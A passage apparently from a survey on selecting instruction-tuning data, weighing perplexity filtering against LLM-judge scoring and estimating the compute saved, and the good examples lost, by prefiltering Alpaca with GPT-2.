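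The most common way to combine perplexity itself with a judge is to check correctness first and then rank by probability, as several methods for choosing between worked solutions do. Liu and colleagues' CTRL also checked quality before ranking rewritten responses by perplexity. These experiments don't isolate what perplexity added to the judge. The regression in *Instruction Mining* comes closer, and perplexity added too little to stay in its formula once the reward score was included.

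Running the perplexity-based score first would save more compute, and Sachdeva and colleagues suggest filtering with a less compute-intensive method before using a large judging model. With the times from *Superfiltering*, scoring Alpaca with GPT-2 and sending only the best fifth to ChatGPT would take about 8 + 24 = 32 minutes instead of 120. But if the two scores are nearly unrelated, the first step would also discard about four-fifths of the examples that the judge would have rated highest. Removing only the 10% with the most extreme perplexity would lose about a tenth of those examples, but it would also reduce the judge's work by only a tenth.
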